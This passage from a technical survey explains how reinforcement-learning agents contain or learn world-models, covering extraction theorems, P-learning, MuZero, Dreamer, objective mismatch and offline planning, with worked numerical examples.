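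A rough calculation suggests that the remaining error came mostly from the agents' limited experience. An agent with 10,000 steps has tried each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times, and estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 trials gives an average error of about 0.03. An agent with 500 steps has tried each combination about 5 times, which gives an average error of about 0.13. These figures are close to the errors at depth 600, so the procedure probably recovered nearly everything the agents had learned.

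However, these agents had an explicit world-model and planned with it. Richens and colleagues hid the model from the extraction procedure, so the experiment shows the procedure works. It doesn't test whether agents trained without a model acquire one.

### Random choices and averages

Many trained agents choose partly at random, which can hide how little they know. Suppose a robot flips a coin to choose between the options of the sticky-door goal. The two options' chances of success add up to 1, so the robot succeeds half the time, however often the door opens. No agent can do better than always succeeding, so the robot's failure rate is never above 0.5, even though it knows nothing about how the door behaves.

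Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves that the limit is a failure rate of 0.5. Any agent below it must reveal the transition probabilities, even if it randomizes. The guarantee is weaker than the earlier one. With p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.19 at depth 51 and 0.046 at depth 501.

Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. "Seven openings in ten pushes" covers 120 sequences, but a choice between two sequences is enough. For example, the robot might choose between aiming for the door to open on the next push and aiming for it to stay shut for several pushes in a row. If an optimal robot prefers aiming for three failures in a row over one opening, but prefers aiming for one opening over four failures in a row, the door opens between about 28% and 32% of the time.

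Nayebi relaxes a different condition. The original theorem requires the agent to meet a standard on every goal, whereas Nayebi requires only a low average regret and treats each either-or goal as a bet. If an event has a 90% chance and the agent bets against it a fraction w of the time, its chance of winning falls from 0.9 to 0.9 − 0.8w, which is a regret of about 0.89w relative to the best possible 0.9. An average regret of 0.1 therefore allows at most 11% of these bets to be wrong. For an event with a 55% chance, the same regret allows 55% to be wrong. Low average regret is thus good evidence that an agent can tell likely events from unlikely ones, but weak evidence of what it knows about events with close to even odds.

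Using an average weakens the guarantee. In the bound of Richens and colleagues, deep enough goals make up for any failure rate below 1. In Nayebi's bound, part of the error depends only on the average regret and doesn't shrink as goals get deeper. With an average regret of 0.1, the error bound never falls below 0.1.

### When the agent can't see the whole state

Nayebi and Cifuentes both extend the theorem to hidden states, and at first their results seem to conflict. Nayebi proves that an agent's bets don't in general reveal its probabilities. An agent that bets on rain might give it a probability of 0.6 or 0.9. The proof constructs two worlds where some probabilities differ but the best bet on every test is the same. Cifuentes proves that the transition probabilities can be recovered even in a world where every state looks the same to the agent.

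The results are compatible because they concern different goals. Cifuentes defines goals by the true states, and the agent doesn't have to notice when it has achieved one. Given unlimited time, a blindfolded robot that moves at random will eventually push the sticky door ten times. It only has to get the first turn right, which requires knowing roughly how often the door opens. The theorem assumes this competence without explaining how a blindfolded robot could have acquired it. Cifuentes acknowledges that if the goals concerned only what the agent observes, an agent in such a world could be optimal without knowing anything about that world. The result might also not hold if the agent were penalized for taking too long.

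Nayebi solves this by having the agent choose between betting on rain and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. An agent that prefers the rain bet to a 55% lottery but not to a 65% one puts the chance of rain between the two. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and an agent that always chooses correctly, the typical error is at most 0.05.

Nayebi's corollary on *informational modularity* proves much less than its name suggests. It applies when an agent's bets fall into separate groups. Suppose half of an agent's bets are about the weather and half are about traffic. If its average regret is low, its memory must usually distinguish histories that call for opposite, confident bets about the weather, and likewise for traffic.

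The memory need not have separate parts for weather and traffic. A single number could encode both, with 1 for dry weather and clear roads, 2 for rain and clear roads, 3 for rain and jams, and 4 for dry weather and jams. To correct only the weather from dry to rain, someone would have to know the code and change 1 to 2 when the roads are clear and 4 to 3 when they are jammed. The corollary is also weak for rare subjects. If only 1% of the bets concern earthquakes, an agent could get every one wrong and add at most 0.01 to its average regret.

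### Solving for the dynamics

Many agents trained without a world-model learn Q-values, which contain more information than the choices alone. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, introduce a method called *P-learning* that works out the dynamics from them. It relies on an equation that correct Q-values satisfy for each goal g:

Q(s, a, g) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · M(s′, g), summed over all next states s′

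M(s′, g), the value of arriving in state s′ with goal g, is the reward there plus the discounted future value calculated from the agent's own Q-values and policy. Ordinary Q-learning takes next states from the world and adjusts Q until the two sides of the Bellman equation agree. P-learning keeps Q fixed and adjusts the transition probabilities P instead.

Suppose a robot takes a lift and may step out into the kitchen, the office or the lobby. Reaching the goal is worth 1, and each step away from the goal multiplies that value by 0.9.

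| Room | Steps to charger | Worth for charger goal | Steps to printer | Worth for printer goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 2 | 0.81 | 3 | 0.729 |
| Office | 2 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Lobby | 1 | 0.9 | 2 | 0.81 |

Assume first that the lift always goes to the same room. If the robot's Q-value for taking the lift is 0.81 when the charger is its goal, the lift doesn't go to the lobby, but it might go to either of the other rooms. They are equally far from the charger, so the robot could be perfect at reaching the charger whichever one the lift goes to. If its Q-value is 0.9 when the printer is its goal, the lift must go to the office.

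Now suppose the lift is unreliable, and the Q-values are 0.828 for the charger goal and 0.8307 for the printer goal. The first value implies that the probability of the lobby is 0.2, since 0.8 × 0.81 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.828. The second then gives probabilities of 0.3 for the kitchen and 0.5 for the office. Each goal provides one equation, and the third is that the probabilities add up to 1.

Letcher and colleagues prove that in a finite world without chance, almost any single reward function is enough, as long as the Q-values are accurate enough. The charger goal is an unlucky exception because it gives two rooms exactly the same value. Adding a little random noise to the rewards breaks such ties, but the smaller the noise, the more accurate the Q-values must be. They also prove that in a finite world with chance, as many goals as there are states are enough for almost any choice of rewards.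 Fewer are enough if each action can lead to only a few known states, as in the lift example.

When the Q-values don't fully determine the world-model, P-learning keeps its starting guess for the undetermined parts. Part of the recovered model may therefore come from the person running the method rather than from the agent.

### Recovered models of an arm and a car

Letcher and colleagues tested P-learning on agents trained without a world-model. In FourRooms, a small grid of connected rooms, one goal was enough to recover a nearly perfect world-model when moves had predictable results. Four goals were enough when wind could push the agent off course, and 20 when it could be teleported.

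Reacher is a simulated two-jointed arm with continuous states, for which the theory requires infinitely many goals of the kind used. The researchers trained the agent on only four, each a target position for the fingertip. Its Q-values were rough, with a normalized squared error of 0.57, where 0 is perfect, but the model that P-learning recovered had an error of 0.00012. A likely reason is that P-learning requires the Q-values to be consistent from one moment to the next, so an error that affects neighbouring states in the same way may have little effect on the recovered model.

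The researchers then trained new policies entirely inside the recovered model, for three goals the agent had never had:

- a fingertip position twice as far from the centre as any training target
- a particular pair of joint angles
- a particular speed of rotation for each joint

All three policies were nearly optimal on the real simulator. The speed goal is the most striking, because no reward in training depended on speed. But speed affects when the fingertip reaches its target, so the Q-values had to depend on it. An agent with a successor representation of positions alone couldn't have handled this goal.

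In one environment, the researchers also compared agents that differed only in the size and shape of their neural networks. Agents that did better on their training goals contained more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between performance and model error. This doesn't show that better models caused the better performance, because larger networks might improve both.

In MountainCar, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. Letcher and colleagues trained one agent on four target positions and another on four target speeds. The two recovered models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics in squared error. The researchers take this as a sign that agents with very different goals can contain similar models. It also means the two models share most of their mistakes, probably because of something common to both agents, such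 as the network design, the training method or P-learning itself. If P-learning is the cause, the mistakes wouldn't be the agents' own.

P-learning doesn't yet cover hidden states or agents without Q-values, and no one has tried it on very large finite worlds.

### Containing a model and keeping it separate

An agent can contain a complete world-model that can't be corrected in any one place. The maze agent with 100 policy tables, one for each goal square, is an example. If the door between squares 37 and 38 is open, the table for goal 38 lists "east" at square 37, and if the door is closed, it lists some other move. Someone could recover the whole map with 180 such lookups, one for each boundary. But if an open door later closes, moves in many tables become wrong, and no single entry can be changed to fix them all.

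The tables pass the tests of reading beliefs out and, for these 100 goals, changing the goal, but they fail the test of correcting one fact. The theorem about either-or goals doesn't cover this agent, whose only goals are single squares. It would cover an agent that also had stored moves for enough either-or goals, just as it covers a competent agent with a transition table and a planner, so it can't be evidence for one design over the other. Richens and colleagues similarly note that their proof shows that a policy encodes a world-model, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

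It is also possible to plan well without ever storing a best current model. Consider a robot that works out its route like this:

1. It starts with any plan.
2. It draws a few possible world-models at random and scores each by how well it fits the robot's observations.
3. For each of these models, it adjusts the plan slightly in the direction that would help if the model were true. The higher the score, the larger the adjustment.
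4. It discards the models and goes back to step 2.

In the delivery robot's earlier choice, the short route saves 10 moves if the door is open and wastes 20 if it is locked. If the models with an open door receive 70% of the total score, the average adjustment is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, which favours the short route. If they receive 60%, it is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, which favours the long one. The robot never stores the number 0.7 anywhere, but it switches routes at 2/3, just like the robot that calculated a probability and planned with it.

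With enough time to replan for each question, this robot would also make the right choices on either-or goals. An experimenter could recover a model from its behaviour that doesn't exist in its memory. The robot has no place where someone could look up its belief about the door, yet it keeps knowledge and goals apart. The goal enters only at step 3, so someone can replace it without affecting how the robot scores the models. A corrected observation changes the scores and therefore every later plan.

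Separation can thus depend on how a program works rather than on what it stores. The sampling robot needs extra computation because it has to repeat the sampling for every new plan, while a stored model would let it do the work once. Programmers could also mix steps 2 and 3 until it was hard to tell which instructions model the world and which plan. It is an open question whether the most efficient planner for a given range of tasks has to keep modeling and planning separate.

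### Extracting the model after training

If a versatile agent contains a world-model anyway, a designer could train it without a separate one and extract the model when needed. The Reacher experiment shows this can work for new goals. Extraction could be especially useful for an existing agent whose training data is gone. Richens and colleagues also suggest using extracted models to check the plans of capable agents in environments that people don't understand well enough to model themselves.

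Extracting a world-model can take many questions, though. The maze has 100 × 4 × 100 = 40,000 possible transitions, counting every square as a possible result of every move. If moves could fail at random, an experimenter who wanted the precision of 25 attempts would need about five questions for each transition, or 200,000 in all, even with an efficient search for the switching point. A robot with a camera has far more possible states than the maze. P-learning avoids the questions but requires access to the Q-values.

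The extracted model is also a copy. Marking the door as closed in the copy doesn't change the agent, which still heads for the door. To correct the agent's behavior, the designer can either plan with the copy, which gives the agent a separate world-model after all, or retrain the agent inside the corrected copy and repeat this after later corrections. If facts change often, it is hard to see what the designer saves by starting without a separate model. Extraction is more attractive when the main aim is to inspect the agent, since that requires reading its beliefs but not changing them.

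An inspector also needs the agent to pursue the test goals as competently as its usual ones, because otherwise a wrong choice could come from poor planning instead of a false belief. The recovered model may omit rare transitions, some of which could be dangerous.

Richens and colleagues go further and argue that avoiding the work of learning the world's dynamics is no longer a good reason for designers to leave out an explicit model, since a general agent has to learn them anyway. This is convincing for agents that must handle many long goals, but it doesn't apply to an agent with a few fixed tasks. A learned policy also keeps its other main advantage, which is that it acts quickly.

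Even a perfect transition function may not let an agent work out everything that follows from a corrected fact. Suppose a corridor light is on whenever a door is unlocked. The transition function records that the two go together, but not whether the lock controls the light or the light controls the lock. An agent can pursue any goal in this building without knowing which. But if someone cuts the power to the light, the agent needs to know whether the door will still open, and it can't tell from the transition function. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to changes in the environment takes more knowledge than adapting to new goals, because it can depend on causal relations like this one.

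## MuZero and Dreamer: how much of the world a model should keep

The designer of an agent with an explicit world-model has to choose what the model should predict. Limiting it to what the current goal requires saves space but can leave out information that a later goal needs. In the MuZero family of game-playing agents, the model predicts only what matters for the agent's goal, while in the Dreamer family it also predicts what the agent will observe.

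### MuZero: predict only what the search needs

AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind, played chess, shogi and Go by searching through possible moves, using rules its programmers had supplied. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, introduced MuZero, which learns a substitute for the rules. It has three learned functions:

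- *Representation:* s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ) turns the observations so far into a hidden state, which is a large array of numbers.
- *Dynamics:* (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ) takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state.
- *Prediction:* (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ) returns a probability for each next action and the expected future reward.

The index k counts imagined steps. MuZero chooses each move by building a tree of possible futures, trying promising actions more often. It runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games.

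In training, the model starts from a recorded position, receives the actions that really followed, and predicts K = 5 steps ahead. Training reduces the sum

Σₖ [ ℓʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + ℓᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + ℓᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ) ]

along with a penalty on large network weights. Each ℓ measures the gap between a target and a prediction. The targets are the real reward u, the eventual result z (in Atari, an estimate of it), and the action probabilities π that the search produced. No term compares the hidden state with the board or the screen, so the hidden state need not contain enough information to redraw either.

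MuZero matched AlphaZero in all three board games and set a new record on a benchmark of 57 Atari games. In Go, its learned model worked as well as the true rules even when the search ran for 10 seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than in training. In Atari, extra search helped only slightly and stopped helping at around 100 simulations. MuZero also played Atari well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the learned policy, so by the end of training the policy alone apparently provided most of the benefit of planning.

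### Dreamer: predict the observations too

DreamerV3, from *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), also learns to reconstruct what the agent sees. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) lists its parts. An encoder compresses the current image xₜ into a code zₜ. A sequence model keeps a memory hₜ of earlier codes and actions, and a dynamics predictor uses this memory to predict the code before the image arrives. From the memory and the code, a decoder reconstructs the image and a reward predictor estimates the reward rₜ. In simplified form, training reduces

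−ln p(xₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ) + β · KL[ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ) ‖ p(zₜ | hₜ) ]

The first two terms are large when the model gives the real image or reward a low probability. The third, weighted by β, measures how much the code predicted without the image differs from the code computed with it. Once this difference is small, the model can run for many steps without images. Dreamer trains a policy on these imagined sequences, and the policy then acts in the real environment without searching. With a single configuration, DreamerV3 learned more than 150 tasks, and it was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch.

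DreamerV3 kept gathering real experience while it learned. In an interview on the podcast TalkRL, its lead developer, Danijar Hafner, explained that this experience patched holes in the world-model. Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, introduced, has to do without this help. It learns from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, in three phases:

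1. One network learns to compress video frames, and a second learns to predict the next compressed frame from earlier frames and actions. It receives a noisy version z̃ of the true frame z, and its main training term is the squared error ‖f(z̃, a) − z‖².
2. The researchers add a policy and a reward predictor for 20 tasks, such as mining iron. These learn to predict the players' actions and the rewards by reducing −Σₙ [ ln p(aₜ₊ₙ | hₜ) + ln p(rₜ₊ₙ | hₜ) ], where hₜ now stands for the network's output for the current task.
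3. The researchers freeze the world-model and improve the policy by trial and error inside it.

Two details keep the goal from distorting the predictions. The policy can use the world-model's internal activity, but the world-model receives no information about the current task, so a goal can affect its predictions only through the actions the agent takes. The frame predictor also learns from ordinary stretches of play rather than the successful clips selected to train the policy. A model trained mainly on successes might predict that digging usually uncovers a diamond.

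Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29% of 1,000 hour-long games and found a diamond in 0.7%, without practising in the real game. An agent built on a pretrained vision-language model and trained to imitate the same players made the pickaxe in 11%. Hafner and colleagues had a person attempt 16 tasks inside the world model, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The person completed 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. However, the model takes in only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason.

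Dreamer 4's world model can do most of its learning from video with no record of the actions taken. When the researchers kept the action labels for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video, the model still got 85% of the benefit of having all the labels by one measure of image accuracy and 100% by another.

### The colour of the walls

MuZero's approach relies on *value equivalence*. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call two models value equivalent, for a chosen set of policies and value functions, if both give the same result for

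E[ r(s, a) + γ · v(s′) ]

in every state s, for every policy and every value function v in the set. This expression, the *Bellman update*, is the expected reward for the next step plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. The two models may disagree about which state that is, provided they agree on its value.

Suppose a robot stands at a junction in one of two buildings. In the first, the left corridor leads to a red room and the right corridor to a blue one. In the second, the colours are swapped. Every room has an exit door, and the robot's only reward is 1 for going through a door. Each room is therefore worth 1, and with a discount of 0.9, each corridor is worth 0.9 in either building. This makes models of the two buildings value equivalent for this goal. A smaller model that treats the two rooms as one would work just as well.

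Now the owner decides to reward the robot only for leaving through a red room. In the first building the left corridor is still worth 0.9 and the right one nothing, while in the second building the values are reversed. A model that has merged the rooms gives both corridors the same value, so a robot using it can only guess, and earns 0.45 on average. Telling the robot its new goal doesn't help, because the model has no record of the colours. The owner can't correct the model after repainting a room either. A model trained to reconstruct images would have had to learn which corridor leads to which colour, so the robot would need only a new reward predictor and a new policy.

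Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of value-equivalent models shrinks as more policies and value functions are added, until only the true model is left. In the maze with 100 squares and four moves, 100 value functions are enough to single out the true model, as long as none is a weighted sum of the others and the policies together cover every move on every square. Letcher and colleagues use a similar fact to recover an environment's dynamics from Q-values.

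### New policies and new rewards

The wall-colour example assumes that the model is perfect for its original goal. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested whether this holds for MuZero. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards each model predicted for sequences of actions with the rewards those actions brought. For the agent's own policy, the predictions were nearly perfect over short sequences but got worse as the sequences grew longer, up to ten steps. Errors were also larger for sequences the agent was unlikely to choose.

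He and colleagues then removed the learned policy's influence on the search, so that the search tried all actions equally, and replaced the learned value estimates with random play inside the model. Planning failed completely with the spacecraft and in Breakout. With the pole it worked to some extent, but much less well than planning with the true rules. So MuZero's policy both saves search time and keeps the search among actions for which the model is fairly accurate, which means that a new policy can't simply replace it.

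These three environments involve no chance. Where chance matters, the training objective itself can cause errors. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) proves that MuZero's value term can be lower for wrong values than for correct ones, even when the model's transition probabilities are exactly right. Suppose a lift arrives half the time, and its arrival is worth 1 and its absence 0. The model draws an outcome at random, and training compares its value with the value of what really happened. With the correct values, the two differ by 1 half the time, so the average squared error is 0.5. Giving both outcomes a value of 0.5 reduces this error to 0.25, but the model then no longer distinguishes a good outcome from a bad one.

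*Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) tested MuZero with new rewards in Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as pushing an object or picking it up. MuZero was trained on 10 or 45 tasks and then tested on new ones. A model-free agent with a nearly identical network was trained and tested the same way. The table gives both agents' success rates. Fine-tuning means further training on the new tasks, for a fifth as many frames as the original training.

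| Agent and number of training tasks | Training tasks | New tasks at once | New tasks after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero, 10 | 97.6% | 26.5% | 94.1% |
| Model-free, 10 | 85.2% | 6.8% | 80.1% |
| MuZero, 45 | 77.2% | 17.7% | 76.7% |
| Model-free, 45 | 55.9% | 10.8% | 78.1% |

MuZero did better than the model-free agent on new tasks, but it failed at most of them until it had more training. This test is harder than moving the goal in the maze, because the agent had to work out what the new task was from recent frames. So gaps in the world-model can't explain all of the low scores.

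Anand and colleagues also trained MuZero to reconstruct images, which makes the model keep more of what the agent has seen. This raised its average score on unseen levels of 16 video games from 0.50 to 0.57, but it made little difference on new robot tasks, where success went from 26.5% to 25.0% in one case and from 17.7% to 18.5% in another. Reconstruction can't supply what the agent never saw, and they suggest that the robot recordings were part of the problem, because an arm that practises only its training tasks produces little data about anything else.

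### Better predictions, worse control

Models that reconstruct images can also fail when only the policy changes. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained five agents that use such models, including DreamerV3 and STORM, to play Pong, a simple form of table tennis scored from −21 to 21. They then froze each world model and trained a new policy from scratch inside it. The goal was the same, but the new policies did far worse in the real game. DreamerV3's score fell from −5.5 to −20.9, and STORM's fell from 18.7 to −21. Across 26 Atari games, the new policy did worse than the original in 23 for DreamerV3 and in all 26 for STORM.

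Lu and colleagues watched the frozen models play out a game and saw balls vanish, reverse in mid-air and pass through paddles. They suggest that a model can help an agent improve without being a reliable simulator, as long as it produces useful practice near the agent's current behaviour and fresh experience keeps correcting it. Their test only partly supported this idea. When they froze the models during training and let the policies keep learning, DreamerV3 and one other agent clearly got worse, but the rest did not follow the same pattern.

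The vanishing ball is a plausible result of the way these models learn. On an image of 64 by 64 pixels, a ball of four pixels covers about 0.1% of the picture. A model can reconstruct the other 99.9% perfectly and be useless for Pong. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, gave this general problem its name. A designer trains the model for one objective and then uses it for another:

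- Training the model: choose the parameters θ that maximize Σ ln p_θ(s′ | s, a) over the recorded steps.
- Using the model: choose the actions that maximize the expected sum of rewards r(s, a).

The first objective doesn't include the reward, so the model may accurately predict details that don't matter while making small errors that are disastrous.

Lambert and colleagues trained 1,000 models of the pole on a cart and 2,400 of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. When they measured accuracy across all kinds of situations, they found no clear relation between a model's accuracy and the reward a planner earned with it. They also took one good model of the cart and searched for small changes to its last layer that would reduce the reward without making its predictions less accurate. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the model's accuracy on its test data rose slightly. Accuracy can still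 be useful, since a perfect model would allow perfect planning, but an imperfect model can improve by the usual measure and become worse for control.

Both groups tried to fix the mismatch by giving more weight to what matters for the task. Lambert and colleagues emphasized situations near the best path, which helped when data were scarce. Lu and colleagues penalized errors in the ball's pixels more heavily. In a matched comparison, this raised the score of policies trained inside one model from −9.6 to −1.0 and inside another from −16.8 to −5.1, though it didn't help STORM. Both methods required someone to know in advance what the agent would need, which put part of the goal back into the model. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) describes the mismatch as often acceptable for an agent with a single task but a critical problem when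 the environment changes.

### One per cent, fifty times

Even a model with small errors in the right places can fail over long stretches, because it predicts each step from its own previous prediction. In the maze, each prediction is either right or wrong, but when the state is a quantity such as a position, a prediction can be slightly off. The outcome then depends on whether the system shrinks or amplifies that error in later steps.

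Suppose a robot moves one metre per step, and the model adds a new error of at most 1 cm, or 1%, each time. Let L be the factor by which each step stretches the gap that is already there. After n steps, the total error is at most

1 cm × (1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹)

| L | Example of such a system | Largest error after 5 steps | Largest error after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | a ball settling at the bottom of a bowl | 4 cm | 10 cm |
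| 1 | a cart rolling on a flat floor | 5 cm | 50 cm |
| 1.1 | a ball rolling off the top of a hill | 6 cm | 11.6 m |

The same 1% error that is harmless in the bowl ruins the prediction on the hill. Similarly, Lambert and Pister (2022) found in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* that the system's own dynamics influenced long-range errors more than the choice of data or model did.

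Designers can largely avoid compounding errors by predicting only a few steps. MuZero trains its model over five steps and uses a learned value to estimate the reward after a simulated line ends. But that value is specific to one goal, so a new goal requires a new value even if the short-range predictions are still good. Hafner and colleagues want longer predictions from Dreamer 4, so they add a little noise to the earlier frames it works from, which makes it less sensitive to its own small mistakes. The 2026 survey *World Models* lists compounding errors among the field's persistent problems.

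### A model of what the agent actually does

MuZero leaves out details that don't affect the reward. A designer can also leave out the results of actions that the agent never takes. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) prove in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* that this can turn an infinite model into a very small one.

Their example is a hidden switch that is either 0 or 1. The agent has two actions: *reset* sets the switch by a fair coin toss, and *hold* leaves it alone. After each action the agent gets a reading of the switch that is right, say, 80% of the time. If the agent resets the switch and reads 1, the probability that the switch is at 1 is 0.8. If it then holds and reads 1 again, the probability rises to 0.94, and after a third reading of 1 it rises to 0.98. The probability never reaches 1, so an agent that can hold indefinitely can arrive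 at infinitely many different probabilities. Each one gives a different prediction for the next reading, so a complete model of this tiny environment needs infinitely many states.

Suppose a simple controller operates the switch. It resets, holds once or twice, and then resets again. Each reset makes the earlier readings irrelevant, so long runs of evidence never build up. Baltieri and colleagues show that a model restricted to this behaviour needs only six states. Five of them cover everything that can happen under the controller. Any action the controller would not take at a given point leads to the sixth, where the model stops making predictions.

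The small model works only while the behaviour stays the same. If the owner wants a more reliable reading and has the controller hold ten times in a row, the model can't predict anything after the second hold, although the switch works as before. A new goal often requires new behaviour, so a model restricted to the old behaviour isn't separable from the goal, even if it contains no reward. The dead-end state at least makes the gap visible, whereas a neural network given an unfamiliar action still produces a prediction, which may be as wrong as the vanishing ball in Pong.

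One remedy is to let the agent explore widely before it has a goal. Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, compared 24 exploration rewards, such as a reward for reaching situations the agent's model predicts badly. They built the world models with DreamerV3 and two variants that don't reconstruct images, and kept task rewards from influencing what the models learned. They then trained policies for specific tasks inside the finished models. On 25 simulated movement tasks, where the agents sensed their own joints directly, many of these policies did as well as an agent trained on the task from the start.

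The results were weaker in Craftax, a game of gathering materials and crafting tools in which the agents saw only images. After five million steps of exploration, the best policy reached 51% of the score of an agent trained for the task. DreamerV3, which reconstructs images, generally did better than the two variants, though the three also differ in other ways. The wide gap between the two settings is probably because Craftax is harder to explore. A simulated body can try most of its movements in a million steps, while an agent in Craftax has to make a pickaxe before it can learn what one does.

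## Planning with a learned model or learning a policy from the same recordings

A designer may have only recordings of earlier behaviour, such as the logs of a warehouse robot, and no way to collect more. The designer could use them to train either a world-model for a planner or a policy that takes the goal as an input. In *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared these options on 23 sets of recordings, which contained what an agent saw and did but no rewards.

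### Six learners and the same recordings

Most of the tests used Two-Rooms, an environment where a dot moves around two rooms joined by a door, shown as a 64-by-64-pixel image. The dot has 200 steps to reach a random point in the other room. In the standard recordings, which total 3 million steps, the dot moves in roughly one randomly chosen direction for 91 steps. These recordings show how the dot moves but contain no goals.

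Five of the six methods learn a policy. The simplest, *goal-conditioned behaviour cloning*, takes one moment in a recording, treats a later moment in the same recording as the goal, and learns to copy the action the dot took. Three others, GCIQL, HIQL and CRL, also learn how promising a state or action is for reaching a goal. The fifth, HILP, arranges states so that the distance between any two reflects the number of steps between them, then learns a policy that can move in any requested direction within that arrangement.

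The sixth method plans with a learned world-model. An encoder h turns each image s into a list of numbers z = h(s), called a *latent state*. A predictor f starts from the first latent state and works forward using only the recorded actions:

ẑₜ = f(ẑₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

Training reduces the sum of ‖ẑₜ − zₜ‖², the squared gap between the predicted and the encoded latent states. If this were the only term, the encoder could give every image the same latent state, which would make prediction trivial but the model useless. Sobal and colleagues therefore added terms that force the latent states to vary, and another that trains the encoder so that the action taken between two successive latent states can be inferred from them.

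To reach a goal image s_g, the planner looks for actions that minimize

Σₜ ‖h(s_g) − ẑₜ‖

The planner samples 500 sequences of actions, predicts where each one leads, and averages them, giving the most weight to those predicted to stay closest to the goal. The dot takes the first action of the averaged sequence, and the planner starts again from the new image. The planner uses the goal only to compute these weights, so changing the goal requires no retraining.

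### Results with good and poor recordings

With all 3 million steps of good data, the policy learned by behaviour cloning reached 86% of its goals, and the one learned by HILP reached all of them. In the first version of *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, the planner reached 79.6%, less than every learned policy. A later version replaced that figure, so the size of the gap is unclear, but the abstract still concludes that policy learning benefits most from plentiful, high-quality data. One explanation in the paper is that the planner learns only the dynamics from a recording, while a policy can also copy the good routes in it.

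With only a few thousand steps of data, the planner reached almost half of its goals, more than any policy did. HILP needed more data than the other policies to do well.

Most of the policies failed when trained on short recordings. Crossing Two-Rooms from one bottom corner to the other takes about 90 steps, but some datasets contained only 16-step fragments. A method that takes its goals from the same recording never trains on a goal more than a few steps away. The planner could join short predictions into a long plan, and HILP could keep moving in the right direction. Both also performed much better than the other methods when the recorded dot changed direction at random on every step and mostly stayed near its starting point.

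In the hardest dataset, no recording passed through the door. HILP still reached every goal, while the planner reached 34% and the other policies between 8% and 26%. A planner can combine recorded moves, but here its model had to predict a crossing that was in none of the recordings. HILP's perfect score shows that a learned policy can join fragments well without a planner, if its representation captures distances correctly. The published abstract describes the planner as comparable to leading policy methods at joining fragments.

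Sobal and colleagues then tested each method in mazes with wall layouts it hadn't seen. The training data was always 1 million steps of random movement, spread across 5, 10, 20 or 40 small mazes. All six methods could solve a single fixed maze at least 97% of the time, but only the planner succeeded reliably in unfamiliar ones, even after training on just five layouts. A policy has to choose the right turn in a maze it has never seen, while the world-model only has to predict how the dot moves near a wall. The planner's network may also have helped. In the mazes it was a small convolutional network, which applies the same rule to every part of an image, so what it learned about one wall carried over to others.

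The last test changed the dot's task from reaching a target to escaping another dot, which chased it along the shortest path. The researchers reversed the sign of the planner's cost so that it looked for actions that led away from the chaser. They similarly reversed HILP's direction of movement. The planner escaped more often than HILP and kept a greater distance from the chaser. The other four policies couldn't be tested because they accept only goals to reach. This is a fairly mild test of changing the goal, since the new goal uses the same distance as the old one.

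Planning was slow. The planner took 13.44 seconds to run a 200-step episode, or about 67 milliseconds per decision, while GCIQL took 0.12 seconds, or about 0.6 milliseconds per decision. Over enough decisions, the extra time exceeds the time needed to learn a new policy for a changed environment. But learning a new policy would also require recordings from that environment, which the planner did not need in the mazes.

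These were simple navigation tasks with no element of chance, and Sobal and colleagues say it is unclear whether the results extend to physical robots.

### When recordings contain someone else's goal

The dot in Two-Rooms wandered without a destination, but most robot recordings show a person or program carrying out a task. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a world-model learns from such experts and is then used for a different goal.

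Suppose an agent on a line stands to the left of a block, and an expert who wants to push the block always moves the agent one step to the right. Let x be the agent's position and a the move, which can be +1 or −1. Two models fit the recordings perfectly:

- x′ = x + a
- x′ = x + 1

The second model predicts x + 1 whatever the action. This does no harm while the goal is to push the block. But if the goal changes to staying away from the block, a planner that tries a = −1 still gets x + 1, so every plan seems to lead to the block.

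More generally, if an expert chooses action a in state s with probability π(a | s), the recorded states follow the rule

T^π(s′ | s) = Σₐ T(s′ | s, a) π(a | s)

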